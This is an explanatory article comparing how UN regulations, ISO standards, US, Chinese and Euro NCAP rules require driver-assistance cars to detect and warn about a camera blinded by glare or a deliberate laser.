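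Reports differ on when the new rules take effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly a month after adoption. January seems more likely for Regulation 185, because changes under the 1958 agreement normally take effect only after a six-month notice period, like the one in a United Nations (2025) notice about Regulation 171.

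### Level 2: a failure or a limit?

UN Regulation 171 has applied to Level 2 systems since 22 September 2024, but it does not cover a lane-keeping system approved under the older Regulation 79 unless the carmaker declares that the system falls under Regulation 171. A new car can therefore steer itself along a lane without meeting the requirements below.

UNECE distinguishes failures, such as a blocked sensor, from system boundaries, the limits of the conditions the carmaker designed the system for. Its list of possible boundaries includes fog, rain and light conditions.

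| | Failure | System boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | The car must be able to detect it | The car must "aim to" detect it |
| **Notice beforehand** | None specified | "Appropriate lead time" if the car detects the limit approaching |
| **Assistance** | Ends safely, and gradually if possible | Ends in a way the driver can control |
| **Signal** | At least a visual one | Immediate; a sound or vibration too if the car starts to cross a lane line |

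According to the regulation's introduction, a car may sometimes miss a requirement worded with "aim to", for example because of external disturbances. A laser could count as either a blockage, like mud on a lens, or a light condition, like low sun. If the carmaker treats it as extreme glare, a car that fails to detect it has not necessarily broken the rule. The carmaker may also declare a boundary that the car cannot detect, as long as the carmaker satisfies the authority that the system remains safe.

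No rule in either column requires a sound at the moment the camera loses its view. A silent message like Tesla's "FSD Degraded" could therefore meet the minimum requirement for a failure warning, though messages must also be timely and unambiguous. The carmaker must allow for the driver's reaction time, but the regulation gives no figure for it.

One clause requires the carmaker to prevent the system from switching rapidly between active and standby. This could limit an attacker who uses a flickering light to provoke repeated alerts.

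### Exact deadlines for inattentive drivers

Regulation 171 is much more specific about drivers who stop watching the road. Above 10 km/h, the car must respond within these times after the driver looks away.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| **5 seconds** | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| **8 seconds** | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
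| **13 seconds** | Told the driver to take direct control |
| **18 seconds** | Begun an automatic response that stops the car |

These are the latest permitted times, and a carmaker can choose shorter ones. In a separate sequence for hands, the first request comes after five seconds without a hand on the wheel, or after up to ten if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. If the car has to begin an automatic stop more than once in a drive, the system must lock the driver out until the next start.

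For this purpose, looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. A driver who studied a camera message or a drawing of the traffic for five seconds would get a request to look up. That is sensible, but it limits how much sensor data a display can usefully show.

Recent amendments would relax the rules on keeping hands on the wheel. Under a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs in April 2026, cars travelling at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads would not have to issue hands-on requests. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions or crossings at road level.

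A larger package, the 02 series, went forward for a vote in June 2026. Norway welcomed its improvements to driver monitoring but objected that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring Level 2 too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It is unclear whether either change has taken effect.

Norway's concern is relevant to interference because a driver with their hands in their lap would have to reach for the wheel before resisting an attack on the steering, such as one using the dirt-like road patch.

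Under the present wording, a car that detects it has passed a system boundary must go into standby. Read literally, this applies even while the car is stopping itself because the driver has not responded. Another proposed change would make an exception for such a stop.

### Does the cybersecurity rule cover a laser?

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a car's life and to assess them for each type of car. Under Regulation 157, carmakers use compliance with Regulation 155 to show that cyberattacks cannot impair automated lane keeping. Regulation 171 requires the carmaker's safety analysis to consider cyberattacks that affect safety.

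The analysis that Regulation 155 requires covers outside manipulation of sensors, at least in part. The regulation's annex of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor, and also mentions false satellite-positioning messages. Carmakers must also consider any other relevant risk, so it is hard to exclude a camera attack merely because the annex doesn't name it.

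The annex classes the magnet as physical manipulation and, as a defence, prescribes measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access. These would not stop someone on a bridge from shining a light at a passing car. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to detect and prevent attacks and to report to the authority at least once a year, but it does not require a warning to the driver.

Regulation 157 has a separate clause on radio interference, which requires that electric and magnetic fields not impair the system. Carmakers show compliance by passing the electromagnetic tests in UN Regulation 10. Those tests use frequencies far below the 76–81 GHz band of most car radars, so passing them is little evidence of how the system would handle a jammer in that band.

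Three voluntary international standards guide the engineering behind these approvals. Under these standards, different specialists handle a blinded camera depending on what blinded it.

| Cause | Standard | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| **The image chip fails** | ISO 26262, functional safety | Does the car stay safe when a component malfunctions? |
| **Low sun dazzles a healthy camera** | ISO 21448, safety of the intended function | Is the design good enough for the conditions? |
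| **Someone aims a laser at the lens** | ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful is the attack, and what should the carmaker do about it? |

This division makes sense for prevention, because a better image chip does not prevent glare from the sun, but less sense for the warning, since the car may be unable to tell the second cause from the third. A narrow, sudden beam could also go untested if the cybersecurity team decides that aiming at a moving car is too hard for the attack to justify a defence, and the glare team tests only natural light.

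Regulation 171 partly addresses this risk. The carmaker's analysis must cover malfunctions, situations in which a fault-free system misinterprets its surroundings, and cyberattacks. The carmaker must also maintain effective communication between its safety and cybersecurity departments. This organisational requirement doesn't guarantee that anyone tests a camera with a laser before the car goes on sale.

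### The United States and China

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard sets out how a Level 2 system must detect glare or hand back control. The main federal safeguard is NHTSA's power to investigate a suspected defect, as with Tesla's visibility alerts, and to seek a recall if the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA can act on failures that no rule covers, but usually only after crashes have revealed them.

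NHTSA learns of some crashes through a standing order, which it loosened in June 2025. Carmakers must report serious Level 2 crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Regulation 171 sets this window at five seconds, but it also requires a yearly count of how often systems switched themselves off because of failures or because they reached their limits, whether or not anyone crashed. These counts could reveal a camera problem earlier, although they wouldn't include failures that the car never detected.

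The US may adopt a more specific requirement for emergency braking. NHTSA's 2024 rule requires the system to monitor continuously for malfunctions, including degradation caused solely by an obstructed sensor, and to alert the driver with a warning light. As issued, the rule was to apply to new cars from September 2029. It covers braking, so it would not apply to a camera fault that affected only lane centring.

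China is moving towards mandatory standards instead. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft standard for Level 2, which it calls combined driver assistance. The draft would take effect in January 2027 and require cars to monitor drivers' hands and eyes. It is unclear whether the ministry has issued the final version. The separate standard for Levels 3 and 4 was complete but awaiting approval in June 2026, as 刘 reported in *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (2026).

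The Level 2 standard would affect far more drivers. In January and February 2026, 69% of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 assistance, according to 刘. Only two Level 3 models had received conditional permission by the end of 2025. In a case about a drunk man who slept in the passenger seat, China's highest court made clear that a driver who switches on driver assistance remains responsible for safety.

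### Points for warnings, and for restraint

Euro NCAP's star ratings influence buyers and therefore carmakers, although it cannot keep a car off the market. Its 2026 protocols reward cars that monitor the driver's eyes and head and adjust their assistance to the driver's state. They also add road drives to the track tests, partly in response to complaints about intrusive systems. Carmakers therefore have reason both to warn inattentive drivers promptly and to avoid needless alerts.

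This helps fill a gap in Regulation 171, which sets minimum warnings but no limit on false alarms. It is less useful for a blinded camera. Euro NCAP's testers cover the front radar in one test, but the cover blocks the sensor completely and continuously, unlike a beam that sweeps across a camera lens for two seconds.

### A camera blinded on a motorway

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h on a European motorway at dusk when someone on a bridge aims a strong beam at its front camera. The radar still works, and the driver can see the road.

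When a Level 2 car approved under Regulation 171 detects the problem, it must show a message and withdraw the affected assistance in a controllable way. Cruise control may continue on radar if the carmaker has shown that it works independently. If the whole system switches off, the clauses on failures do not require the car to stop itself, so nobody may be steering if the driver misses the message.

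A Level 3 car must request a takeover and drive on with its remaining sensors. If it held its speed for ten seconds, it would travel 306 metres, then another 117 metres while braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. It would stop nearly 18 seconds after the request.

| Rules | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **UN driving rules** | A message and a controlled end to assistance | A takeover request, continued driving, then an automatic stop |
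| **UN Regulation 155** | Risk assessment before approval | The same |
| **United States** | No specific duty; defect powers and crash reports | The same, with wider crash reporting |
| **China** | Driver responsible; mandatory standard drafted | Conditional permission; mandatory standard awaiting approval |
| **Euro NCAP** | Rating points, with no legal duty | No legal duty |

Every UN requirement to warn the driver applies only once the car has detected a problem. If the beam is too weak or too brief for the car to recognise, a Level 2 car is not required to warn the driver at that moment. A Level 3 car must also avoid causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. After a crash, the dispute would be over whether the carmaker should have foreseen the beam.

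None of these rules requires the car to detect that the light was deliberate or to tell the driver so, though that matters little for the takeover.

If the attacker also jammed the radar, the Level 3 car could treat the loss of both sensors as a severe failure and begin stopping at once. The approval tests would not show what a Level 2 car would do, because Regulation 171 requires the authority to simulate a fault in at least one unit, but not to check how the system reacts when several fail together.
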